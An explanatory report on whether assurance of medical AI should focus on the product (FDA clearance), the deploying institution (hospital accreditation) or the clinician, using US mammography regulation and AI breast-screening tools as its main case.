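# Should AI assurance target the model, the institution that deploys it, or the individual user?

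## Three things that can be certified: the product, the organisation and the person

Assurance means gathering and judging evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose mistakes can hurt people, such as a program that looks for tumours on a scan, the evidence can concern the product, the organisation that deploys it, or the person who acts on its output. In medicine, regulators approve devices, outside bodies accredit hospitals, and governments license doctors.

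AI puts some strain on that arrangement. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, says AI-enabled devices are a routine part of clinical practice. Hospitals use them to detect tumours and abnormal heart rhythms, and patients use them at home to manage conditions such as diabetes. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the main US regulator of medical devices, designed its rules for static devices with specific medical purposes. AI software can change after a hospital has bought it, and its results depend heavily on the patients it is used on and how staff use its output. It is therefore an open question how much assurance should focus on the product, the hospital and the clinician.

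### Model, product, deployment and use

People use "the AI" to mean several things. The model is the trained component alone. In breast screening, it is software that takes in an X-ray image and returns a score. One model can be used in many products, and a general-purpose model that other companies build on is called a foundation model. The product is the model with its interface, instructions and safeguards, as sold for a stated use. In medicine, the product is legally called a device, and its intended use is the purpose, patients and setting that the manufacturer declares and the regulator reviews. The deploying institution, such as a hospital, decides which scanners feed the product and who sees the result. The user is the clinician or patient who acts on the output.

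Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the next. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that ran a commercial model on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms from the national screening programme. The model reached an "area under the curve" of 0.93, which means that, given a random examination with cancer and a random one without, it scores the one with cancer higher 93% of the time. This figure describes the model's performance on those images. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the model read every examination first and a radiologist saw only the high-scoring ones. Human reading would fall by about 70%, but 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected would be missed. These two figures apply only to that workflow and its cut-off score, and not to one in which a radiologist reads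 every examination alongside the model.

The study was also retrospective, so no radiologist acted on the scores. It could not measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better, because that requires studying people as they use the product.

### Who checks, and what happens on failure

A regulator, or a body it designates, checks the product, mostly before sale, using evidence from the manufacturer about the intended use. A product that passes receives clearance or approval, which allows the manufacturer to market it for that use. The FDA has several routes to clearance or approval, with different evidence requirements. A product that fails cannot be marketed, and one later found to be dangerous may be recalled. A single review serves every hospital that buys the product, which saves a lot of repeated work, but the reviewers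 do not see how it works with each hospital's patients and staff.

An organisation is accredited when an outside body finds that it meets set standards. Surveyors review staff, equipment, records and procedures, and return periodically. An organisation that fails can lose its accreditation and, depending on the field, its right to operate or its payments from insurers. Some accreditors now have programmes for hospitals' use of AI. The hospital is also the natural place for local validation, which means testing a product on its own patients and in its own workflow.

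Checks on the person apply to clinicians but not to patients who use an AI product at home. The United States has four such checks, and they are easy to confuse.

| Check | Who makes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Licensure | A state government | Whether the person may practise the profession at all |
| Board certification | A specialty board, usually private | Whether the person has shown competence in a specialty such as radiology |
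| Credentialing | The hospital | Whether the person's licence, training and record are genuine and adequate |
| Privileging | The hospital | Which procedures the person may do there |

A surgeon who moves to another hospital in the same state keeps the licence and board certificate but must be credentialed again, and the new hospital may refuse privileges for an operation that the old one allowed. If a hospital withdraws privileges, the surgeon loses only the work done there, whereas a surgeon whose licence is revoked can no longer practise anywhere in the state.

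### Mammography, where all three apply at once

Congress combined the three kinds of check for breast X-rays in the Mammography Quality Standards Act of October 27, 1992. According to the FDA's *Mammography Quality Standards Act (MQSA) and MQSA Program*, the Act covers every US mammography facility except those of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The FDA's *MQSA National Statistics* lists 8,963 certified facilities and 26,539 accredited machines as of March 1, 2025. Facilities reported about 43 million procedures a year, but this total is approximate because each facility reports its volume only at re-accreditation, every three years.

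The eCFR's *Quality standards*, in the version current to July 2026, sets out the detailed federal requirements, starting with the product. Every device used in mammography must have met the FDA's premarket requirements for a device of that type and intended use. General-purpose X-ray machines may not be used, even with special attachments. A single view of a test object that stands in for a standard breast may deliver no more than 3.0 milligray of radiation. A medical physicist must survey the equipment at least once a year, and must also evaluate it whenever the facility installs a machine, reassembles one or changes a major component. The facility must correct every problem the evaluation finds before putting the machine into service.

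The facility itself needs a certificate, which requires accreditation from a state body or a private nonprofit that the FDA has approved. The accreditor reviews equipment, staff, practices and a sample of clinical images, and a government inspector visits at least once a year. By January 1, 2025, the FDA had records of fiscal year 2025 inspections at 3,435 facilities. Of those inspections, 76.7% found no violation, 22.1% found a Level 2 violation at worst, and 1.2% found a Level 1 violation, the most serious kind. These percentages don't measure how many cancers were missed.

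Under the eCFR text, the physician who reads the images needs a state licence and either board certification in a suitable specialty or at least three months of formal training in mammography. A newcomer must also have 60 hours of documented education and, normally, have read 240 examinations under supervision in the preceding six months. To stay qualified, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every 24 months and earn 15 education credits every 36 months. A physician who reads too few examinations must read up to 240 under supervision before working alone again.

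Licences, hours and volumes are inputs. The regulations also require a yearly audit that comes closer to measuring results, in which the facility compares each physician's readings with what pathologists later found. It must calculate three figures for each physician and for the whole group: the share of positive readings followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, and the share of women called back for more images. The regulations set no pass mark, but a designated physician reviews the figures, tells colleagues their results and documents any follow-up.

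A recent case shows how the sanctions work and how late they can come. The FDA's *Mammography Problems at Mammography Center of Monterey in Monterey, California* (2026) describes consumer complaints that the centre was not sending reports within 30 days or transferring records on request. Its accreditor, the American College of Radiology (ACR), demanded corrective action on October 31, 2025 and revoked the accreditation on December 17. Five days later the FDA put the centre's certificate out of effect, which made it illegal for the centre to perform mammography. The ACR carried out a special review of the images only after that, and in June 2026 it reported that some had severe deficiencies. The FDA ordered the centre to warn at-risk patients examined on or after December 22, 2023. The centre had not done so by August 28, and the FDA warned the public itself.

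The facility check could stop the work, which no review of the X-ray machine's design could have done. But the centre came to attention because of late paperwork, and the suspect images went back two years before the certificate lapsed, despite yearly inspections.

### Adding an AI reader

Suppose a US facility with all its certificates in order now buys an AI program, such as MammoScreen 4, to help read its mammograms. According to the clearance information that Innolitics republishes, the software marks suspicious findings on the image and scores them while the radiologist reads, but nobody should decide a patient's care solely on its analysis.

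The product check covers this software. The ACR reports that the FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support keeps image-analysis tools under the agency's oversight, and the mammography regulations require premarket authorisation for all devices regardless of that guidance.

The facility check only partly covers the AI software. The mammography regulations do not mention AI, and their latest amendment (Federal Register, 2023) added breast density to the information that patients and their doctors receive. For digital equipment, a facility's quality programme must follow the recommendations of the image receptor's maker, but the AI software may well come from another company. The *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline MPPG 17.a*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, notes that the standards date from the age of film and that the screens on which radiologists now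 read images are treated much like the old film processors. Stretching the rules to cover an AI reader too would not help much, because the equipment tests measure image quality, and software can give a wrong score to a perfect image.

Local settings make the gap more serious. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Updated Version of 3D Mammography Algorithm from Lunit*, reports that version 1.2 of Lunit's program has selectable thresholds. These trade sensitivity (the share of cancers the software flags) against specificity (the share of healthy women it does not flag). Two facilities with the same cleared product could therefore run it quite differently, and the mammography regulations have no standard for choosing a threshold.

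The yearly outcomes audit should detect a large fall in cancer detection, whatever the cause. It is slow, because it has to wait for diagnoses. It also compares pathology only with the physician's reading, so the figures would not show whether the software had missed tumours or the radiologist had come to rely on it too much.

The federal requirements for physicians do not change when they use AI. Reading 960 examinations with AI marks on the screen counts the same as reading 960 without them. A physician needs eight hours of training before reading images from a new type of mammography, but on an ordinary reading this rule does not apply to an AI reader, because it is not a new way of making the image. The manufacturer warns against relying on the software alone. Following that warning requires knowing when to overrule the software, a skill that the federal standards do not require anyone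 to teach or test.

All this assumes that a radiologist reads every image, which is no longer always true in Europe. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the Berlin company Vara had received the first European authorisation for software that can report a normal mammogram with no radiologist involved. At least one radiologist must read all the remaining mammograms; the usual European practice is two. Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in the X-ray hardware and the software's daily performance at each site, and can return a site to full human reading if the values leave set limits. The manufacturer has in effect taken on some of the continuing checks that US law assigns to the facility. Vara's best-known evidence is a study it paid for of more than 460,000 women, which found that double reading supported by AI detected more cancers than ordinary double reading. As The Next Web's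 *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out, that is a different use from the one now authorised.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 8526* (2026) would go further. It would let an AI system replace the physician whom the mammography law now requires, and would no longer require the interpreting physician's signature. The bill does not require software to complete an equivalent of the 240 supervised readings. Representative Schweikert introduced it in April, and it went to committee.

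### Three tests for dividing the work

Certification of the product, the organisation and the person can be used together, and the three already depend on one another. A US mammography facility keeps its certificate only if its machines have marketing permission and its physicians have the required training and have read enough mammograms. The inspector can ask to see the records. Three tests help decide which kind of certification should do which part of the work.

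Failures of the product, the organisation and the person can be found at different points. If a model misses a certain type of tumour everywhere, that fault is best found before sale. A poor match between the software and one hospital's scanners appears only at that hospital, and a radiologist's habit of accepting the software's wrong marks appears only in the reading room.

Another question is who answers for harm. Every US mammography report must name the physician who interpreted the images. If that physician misses a cancer that the software also failed to mark, the manufacturer, the facility and the physician have each passed a check, and each can blame the others. If software alone reports the mammogram as normal, there is no interpreting physician to name.

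Finally, an update affects the three kinds of certificate differently. Hall reports that Lunit's version 1.2 received its own FDA clearance. A facility that installs such an update keeps its accreditation, and its radiologists keep their licences, although the tool they use now behaves differently. Performance can also drift without an update, because the patients or scanners have changed, and the manufacturer then has no new version to submit for review.

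## Approving the product before it is sold

The FDA has most of its power over a medical AI product before the first sale. For each product, it decides whether the software is legally a device, how risky that type of device is, and what evidence the manufacturer must supply. All three decisions depend heavily on the manufacturer's declared use.

### Which software counts as a device

US law defines a medical device by its purpose. The definition covers an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and that does not work mainly by chemical action in the body (quoted in Gerke, Babic and colleagues, *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, 2020). The FDA decided in the late 1980s that medical software could meet this definition (Kim, *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical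 AI*, 2026), so a program on an ordinary laptop can be a device.

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of this software. The most important exemption for AI concerns clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional make decisions about a patient. The guidance now in force is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on January 29. Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

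- It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace or a stream of glucose readings.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, discharge summaries, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

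Radiology AI stays under FDA review because of the condition about images. Urgent uses fail the condition about independent review, because the FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the basis for the software's output. Software that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's records and sounds an alarm is therefore a device. A program that estimates someone's future risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be sold without FDA review, but a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours cannot.

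The January revision loosened one important rule. Since 2022 the FDA had held that software naming a single diagnosis or treatment, instead of a list of options, was a device. It still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate. A developer can now sell a program that suggests a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained how a developer should judge that only one option is appropriate.

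They also note that the guidance leaves open how chatbots for clinicians could meet the four conditions. FDA official Aneesh Deoras partly answered this at a town hall in March, saying that software built on a large language model may qualify if it lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendations (FDA town hall transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). Whether software does this is hard to judge, because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any answer. A doctor who checks the justification learns whether the advice is defensible, but not how the model arrived at it.

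Critics also object to how the FDA treats urgent decisions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's commentary, the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is weak support for a rule used to decide which products need review, but Kim cites better evidence from recent experiments, in which wrong AI advice harmed medical decisions considerably more than correct advice improved them.

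Software for patients is still legally a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals, but in practice much of it is not held to the FDA's device requirements. *AI and Health Care*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the FDA has chosen not to enforce those requirements against symptom checkers, which question a user and return a ranked list of possible conditions, and that the Cures Act exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. Developers may ask the FDA whether a product is exempt, but they do not have to.

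### Risk classes and the routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk devices such as toothbrushes and scalpels, whose makers mostly register them and follow general rules on labelling, manufacturing and reporting problems. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs, and the FDA can add "special controls", such as a performance standard, for a particular type of device. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves.

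The FDA assigns a class to each type of device rather than to each product. As Kim explains, the manufacturer proposes an existing category that fits the product's purpose and medical indication, and the product takes on that category's class unless the FDA objects. The technology inside rarely affects the class. A program that analyses snoring and one that assesses strokes within six hours of onset are both in Class II. Of the 1,247 AI devices that Kim counted, 16 were in Class III and the rest in Class II. The five largest categories hold nearly half of all AI devices, and none of them has a special control that deals with AI.

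A device's class largely determines which route it takes. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the number of AI devices that had taken each route by September 2026.

| Route | Which products | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a product already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that product | 1,553 |
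| De Novo classification | New types of low or moderate risk | That general controls, with special controls if needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, normally with extensive human trials | 21 |

The FDA's list contains 1,614 devices, of which 96% came through the 510(k) route and 76% are for radiology. Mesko reports that none of the devices uses generative AI or a large language model. The list is incomplete. According to the vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA finds entries by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, and the latest decision on the list dates from June 29.

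In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer compares its product with an older one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the new product must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The predicate may itself have been through a 510(k), so products form long chains. Kim traces WRDensity, an AI program from 2020 that assesses breast density on mammograms, through its chain of predicates back to 1991, where the FDA's records of the chain stop. Many of those predicates contained no AI.

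The FDA tells applicants to supply performance data "such as bench, animal, or clinical" testing, so Kim goes too far in describing the route as having no testing requirement. A draft FDA guidance sets out the most common situations in which a 510(k) may need clinical data. Most AI submissions can still do without a prospective study, in which researchers follow new patients. Results on stored scans may be enough.

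The De Novo route requires more original reasoning. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, it is only for new types of device with no predicate. Under the eCFR text, the manufacturer must summarise the probable risks to health, match each with a mitigation and, for a Class II device, propose special controls. Later products can use the new device as their predicate. Premarket approval is the most demanding route, with factory inspections before approval and annual reports after it.

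The Cato Institute estimates that the simplest software 510(k) costs a few hundred thousand dollars and that a complex Class III device with clinical trials costs tens of millions. Review can take up to a year.

### The argument for putting the effort here

There is a good case for doing most of the assurance work before sale. The developer chose the training data, ran the tests and wrote the warnings, so it knows the system and controls it. One competent review protects every buyer. The regulator can keep an unsafe product off the market, whereas a hospital that finds a fault can protect only its own patients. If all of this holds, it makes sense to ask much less of hospitals and clinicians.

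Mammography shows the appeal of testing a product before it is sold. The average certified US facility performs about 4,800 procedures a year. Screening finds only a handful of cancers per 1,000 women, so a typical facility would need years to measure precisely how many cancers an AI reader misses. A manufacturer can collect thousands of cancer cases from many hospitals and measure this in one study.

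### What the developer knows and controls

A programmer can usually say what each part of an ordinary program does, but nobody can do this for a large neural network, because training sets its internal numbers and each number's effect depends on the others. Developers therefore learn how a model behaves mainly by testing it, and the test data limits what they can learn. Kim describes an experiment in which researchers retrained BERT, an early language model, several times and changed only the random starting values of its last layer. Accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. This undermines the comparison at the centre of the 510(k) route, because two models with the same "technological characteristics" can perform quite differently.

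A regulator has less control over a product once it is on sale. The FDA authorised Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke to notify a physician that a scan may show a stroke and needs reading soon, but not to diagnose strokes. Kim worries that doctors who find the notifications usually right will start to treat them as diagnoses, and that this could become normal care without anyone having tested it. Kim offers no evidence that it has happened with this product, but doctors often, and lawfully, use devices for purposes the FDA has not authorised.

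General-purpose chatbots are a harder case because their developers declare no medical use. The Cato Institute notes that millions of Americans take health questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, yet none of the three is regulated as a medical device because the law depends on the developer's intended use. Developers also hesitate to improve these systems for medical use, according to Cato, since the FDA might take that as evidence of intent. OpenAI kept ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, within the general wellness exemption. So the company best placed to test a chatbot on medical questions has a legal reason not to present it as a medical product. The FDA asked for comments in 2026 on how to review generative AI devices, but such a review would cover only chatbots that count as devices.

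### How far one review protects every buyer

A single review can protect everyone only if the evidence is good and holds in other hospitals. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), by Windecker and colleagues, examined what manufacturers had disclosed when the FDA authorised their products. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for about half of the devices and stated that there had been none for another quarter. Most of the studies were retrospective, and only 2% were randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women, and only a quarter addressed age groups, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients would often find no figure that applied to them.

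Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI medical device authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Results had been posted for twelve, and three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for patient outcomes.

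The title overstates what the method can support. The researchers collected trial numbers from the FDA's summaries and ran automated searches for publications, so they could easily have missed a trial that a hospital organised after clearance. They found trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices, but this probably reflects the limits of the search as much as the state of the evidence, so three is better read as a minimum. The result still matters for product review because it shows how rarely a manufacturer's public file leads to proof that patients did better.

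Even a sound accuracy study may not predict how well a product will work at a new hospital. Kim reports a 2022 review of 86 deep-learning systems for radiology, in which 70 performed worse on data from outside their development sets. Performance fell by 5% or less for about half of the systems, but by more than 20% for a few. A hospital can't tell from the average how large the drop will be on its own patients. A better study before sale would reduce this uncertainty, particularly if it covered many hospitals, but the manufacturer cannot test at a hospital that has not yet bought the product.

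### Keeping unsafe products off the market

Recall data give some indication of the problems that review misses. A recall here can be a correction, such as a software patch, or a removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Overall, 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

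Some of this sounds worse than it is, because the 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and a few devices were recalled many times. By the same study's estimate, 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year.

More importantly, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. An equally plausible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

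Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices from the same FDA list, so the two studies are not independent. They counted 43 recalled devices up to August 2024. Their raw figures agree with the earlier study, with manufacturers recalling 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Ren and colleagues also separated software-only products from AI built into equipment, a distinction Lee and colleagues did not list among their adjustments. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of the software-only products.

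When the analysis accounts for this and other features, the effect of a clinical study looks much smaller. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Each estimate's range ran from under 2% to over 12%, so the data are compatible with no difference. These two papers do not establish that clinical studies prevent recalls, though such studies may well do so.

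Ren and colleagues also classified the problems behind the recalls. The most common kind, found in 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned how people used the product or their failure to use it as the manufacturer expected. Problems with the software's operation came next, in 11 devices. Review before sale can improve instructions and screen design, but it can't determine how a busy department will use the product a year later.

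Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. Someone has to notice a fault and report it, and a missed tumour does not look like a malfunction. Kim lists several FDA monitoring programmes that received incomplete or inaccurate reports, and the agency warns against using its main database of device problems to calculate rates. A low recall rate may mean that the devices are safe or that nobody has looked closely. The FDA had no chance to refuse exempt software or general-purpose chatbots before they were sold.

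### Lighter review or stricter review

Some critics think the FDA already asks for too much. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, criticized the 2022 guidance on these grounds in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). He argues that AI is most useful inside the electronic patient record, where it can combine laboratory results, scan reports and consultation notes. He warns that if combining these sources makes software a device, the whole record system might need review, and its developers will leave the useful features out. Gottlieb would exempt tools that inform a clinician's decision without making it, provided they meet FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then check with data from actual use that the tools improve decisions.

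The 2026 revision relaxed some of the rules, with leniency towards single recommendations and a broader reading of "medical information", but it kept the limits on images and urgent decisions. Gottlieb's point about lost benefits deserves weight, because patients also lose something when a useful tool is never built, and recall databases don't record that loss.

The Cato Institute is more concerned with cost and delay. A year's review is a long time when developers release new models every few months, although the FDA can now authorise some later changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. For general-purpose chatbots, Cato proposes that the FDA not enforce device rules if developers report harmful events, disclose information about their systems and send regular performance updates. This would give the FDA more information about chatbots than it gets now, but the same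 arrangement would remove a check on products that already need clearance. Both Cato and Gottlieb rely on evidence gathered after sale, the area where Kim finds the FDA's record weakest.

Kim wants stricter review because, in Kim's view, AI should not be classed as a device at all. An engineer can tell a lot about what a catheter can safely do from its shape, but the effects of a neural network, like those of a drug, can be learned only by testing it. Kim sets out three possible reforms. First, Congress could keep AI under device law but let a product claim a predicate only after it has performed at least as well as the predicate on recent data that it was not trained on. Congress could also let the FDA refuse clearance because of likely uses that the manufacturer has not declared. A second, bolder reform would regulate medical AI as a drug, which would bring clinical trials, but the reviewers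 would have little experience of software. Third, the FDA could create a new centre for AI, which Kim considers the better option in the long run.

The test against a predicate is the easiest of these to defend. It directly addresses the weakness in substantial equivalence, and a manufacturer could run it on stored data without the expense of a full trial. Lee and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which clearance lapses unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data within a set time. That would let a promising product reach patients early while still requiring the manufacturer to find out whether it works. Neither reform would cover software that is exempt from review.

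### Reviewing the system in use

Gerke and colleagues think that lighter and stricter product review share a limitation, because the product is only one part of what affects the patient. Staff enter the data, a doctor responds to the output, and an insurer decides what to pay for. They cite an earlier generation of software for mammograms, which Medicare encouraged with payments in the early 2000s. Physicians did no better with the software than without it, and in some ways did worse, because of how they worked with it.

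Their example is a hospital alarm whose software is updated to warn of a patient's collapse 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and rate of false alarms. On any test of the product, this is an improvement. But nurses may see that a patient looks well when the alarm sounds, and begin to doubt and ignore the alarms. Similarly, a regulator may authorise a product because a doctor can always overrule it, but insurers may then pay only for the treatment it recommends.

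Under a full "system view", the regulator would approve a product for a particular hospital, perhaps with named and trained users, after looking at the hospital's staffing, workflow, insurance and liability. Approval would be provisional, since any of these can change while the software stays the same. Britain's fertility regulator does something similar for a few techniques, licensing individual clinics to perform them and approving each patient's treatment.

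Gerke and colleagues accept that this is beyond today's regulators, who lack the staff, the expertise and possibly the legal authority. The FDA also insists that it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Gerke and colleagues propose smaller steps that work through the manufacturer: studies of how doctors and nurses react to the output, trials in the settings where the product will be used, monitoring after sale and periodic retraining. The FDA has already used this kind of power. In 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, it required the manufacturer to train users to take good enough images.

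These steps would make product review more realistic, but they leave the manufacturer responsible for conditions that the hospital controls. Gerke and colleagues themselves compare adopting medical AI with hiring an employee. A test taken before hiring does not show how a doctor will perform in an existing team, so the employer has to keep assessing the doctor's work.

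## Accrediting the institution that deploys the system

Outside bodies have inspected American hospitals for decades, and since 2024 three of them have started programmes for medical AI. These programmes are voluntary, and they mainly examine how an organisation manages its AI tools rather than how well the tools work.

### How hospital accreditation works

The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit organisation, accredits most US hospitals. Its standards cover areas such as infection control, medication and staffing, and each standard has "elements of performance" that a surveyor can check one by one. Surveyors usually arrive unannounced, about once every three years. They check records, then choose individual patients and trace their care through the hospital, asking staff in each department what they did. The hospital must correct any failings by a deadline, and surveyors return if a finding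 is serious, but few hospitals lose their accreditation.

No federal law requires hospitals to seek accreditation. But Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions for safety and quality, and it accepts accreditation by an approved body as proof. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, call the accreditation requirements a precondition for billing public and private insurers. That is slightly too strong, because a hospital can instead ask a state agency to inspect it against Medicare's conditions. Few hospitals could survive without Medicare patients, so nearly all undergo one inspection or the other.

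Accreditors can ask for results as well as policies. The Joint Commission already requires hospitals to report performance figures, and those for 2026 focus on maternal health, patient safety and psychiatric care.

### What the AI programmes examine

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The trade magazine 24x7 described the guidance as the first step in a plan that would continue with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certificate.

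Palmieri and colleagues summarise the guidance in seven elements. A hospital should have a governance committee that chooses and oversees AI tools and reports to the board. It should protect patients' privacy, secure its data, train staff for their roles, and report AI safety incidents confidentially to independent bodies. The other two elements deal more directly with how well the tools work. The hospital should obtain the vendor's validation and bias data and test each tool on local data before using it. It should then keep monitoring its tools, more often for those closer to patient care.

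The guidance leaves the hospital to decide what counts as good enough, among other things. For instance, it advises telling patients about AI "when appropriate", and Palmieri and colleagues ask whether every radiologist's report now needs a disclaimer. In December 2025, when they wrote, the Joint Commission had not made any of the guidance an accreditation requirement. A hospital could ignore the guidance and still bill Medicare, although a court might take it into account after an injury.

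The certificate followed in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring safety and effectiveness, and transparency and training. Any healthcare organisation may apply, even one the Joint Commission does not accredit. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, reviewers assess whether the organisation has sound governance and do not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate.

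Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system, was the first organisation to earn the Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification. It announced in July that the review had covered its management of AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). Its medical informatics chief said it had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026). A voluntary certificate will tend to attract first the organisations that have already worked on their AI governance and so need it least.

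URAC, another accreditor, launched its AI programme in 2025 and made its first three awards in August 2026. The recipients were Guidehealth, which runs platforms for managing the health of groups of patients; SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy; and RediMinds, an AI consultancy whose tools also support a centre for resolving disputes. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) describes none of them as a hospital. URAC accredits developers as well as users. Its assessors look at how an organisation handles risk, monitoring and transparency in daily work, rather than examining the code in isolation.

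Pennic reports that the assessment led RediMinds to write formal rules on "shadow AI", meaning unvetted AI tools that employees use, and to restrict what staff may enter into public chatbots. Product review would not have caught these tools, because employees were bringing them in themselves.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) has gone furthest towards checking individual tools. In June 2024 it launched a recognition scheme called ARCH-AI (American College of Radiology, 2024), and Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* later reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined. The ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* requires a facility to keep an inventory of its models, have local experts assess each model on local data, and have a way to monitor performance. The facility itself attests that it meets these requirements,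 and the scheme has no minimum score.

On December 1, 2026, the ACR announced a full accreditation programme. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), it will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Assessors will examine governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local validation, staff training and continuous monitoring. The programme will also cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate. This is valuable because the facility may be the only party other than the vendor that tests such tools.

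The accreditation builds on a practice standard that the ACR's council approved earlier in the year. The American College of Radiology (2026) says facilities should test each tool before deployment, watch for drift, and define "stop rules", the conditions under which they will stop using it. The version put to the council, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, adds that each practice should agree on its measures of acceptable performance before testing begins and decide who has the authority to take a tool offline.

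### Process or measured performance

The published descriptions of these programmes contain no minimum accuracy that a tool must reach at the hospital. There is a fair reason for this, since a program that looks for strokes needs different measures from one that drafts clinical notes, and a children's hospital may need a different standard from a hospital with mostly elderly patients. A practice that must fix its measures in advance can't lower its standard after a disappointing result. But it can choose a low standard at the start, and an assessor who has no benchmark will find it hard to object.

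The ACR's registry, Assess-AI, could supply benchmarks. It uses a language model to extract the finding from the radiologist's written report, then compares that finding with the tool's output. A facility can then compare its results with national figures from other sites that use AI for the same purpose.

This comparison is only as reliable as the radiologist's report. If the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the registry records agreement. Automation bias makes that more likely, and a department that relied too much on its software would look better than one that questioned it. So the registry should be good at detecting when a tool starts to behave differently at one site, but it is a poor way to count missed disease. The uses the ACR names include assessing breast density but not detecting breast cancer. For cancer, the yearly audit of mammography readings against pathology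 is a better template.

### Why the hospital is a good place to check

Only the hospital can see how a tool works on its own patients and in its routines, and then find out what happened to those patients. It can also switch the tool off the same day, without waiting for a regulator or manufacturer. In Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*, the ACR's leaders cite the gap between premarket tests and everyday performance as a reason for accreditation.

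*The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people in the United States and Britain, most of them radiologists or medical physicists. One British radiologist described cases in which the AI flagged a brain haemorrhage but a radiologist reviewed the scan and found none. The treating clinician could also see the AI result, and either acted on it or questioned the radiologist's opinion. The interviewee had heard of a physician who insisted on a call in the middle of the night to a specialist at another centre to confirm that there was no haemorrhage.

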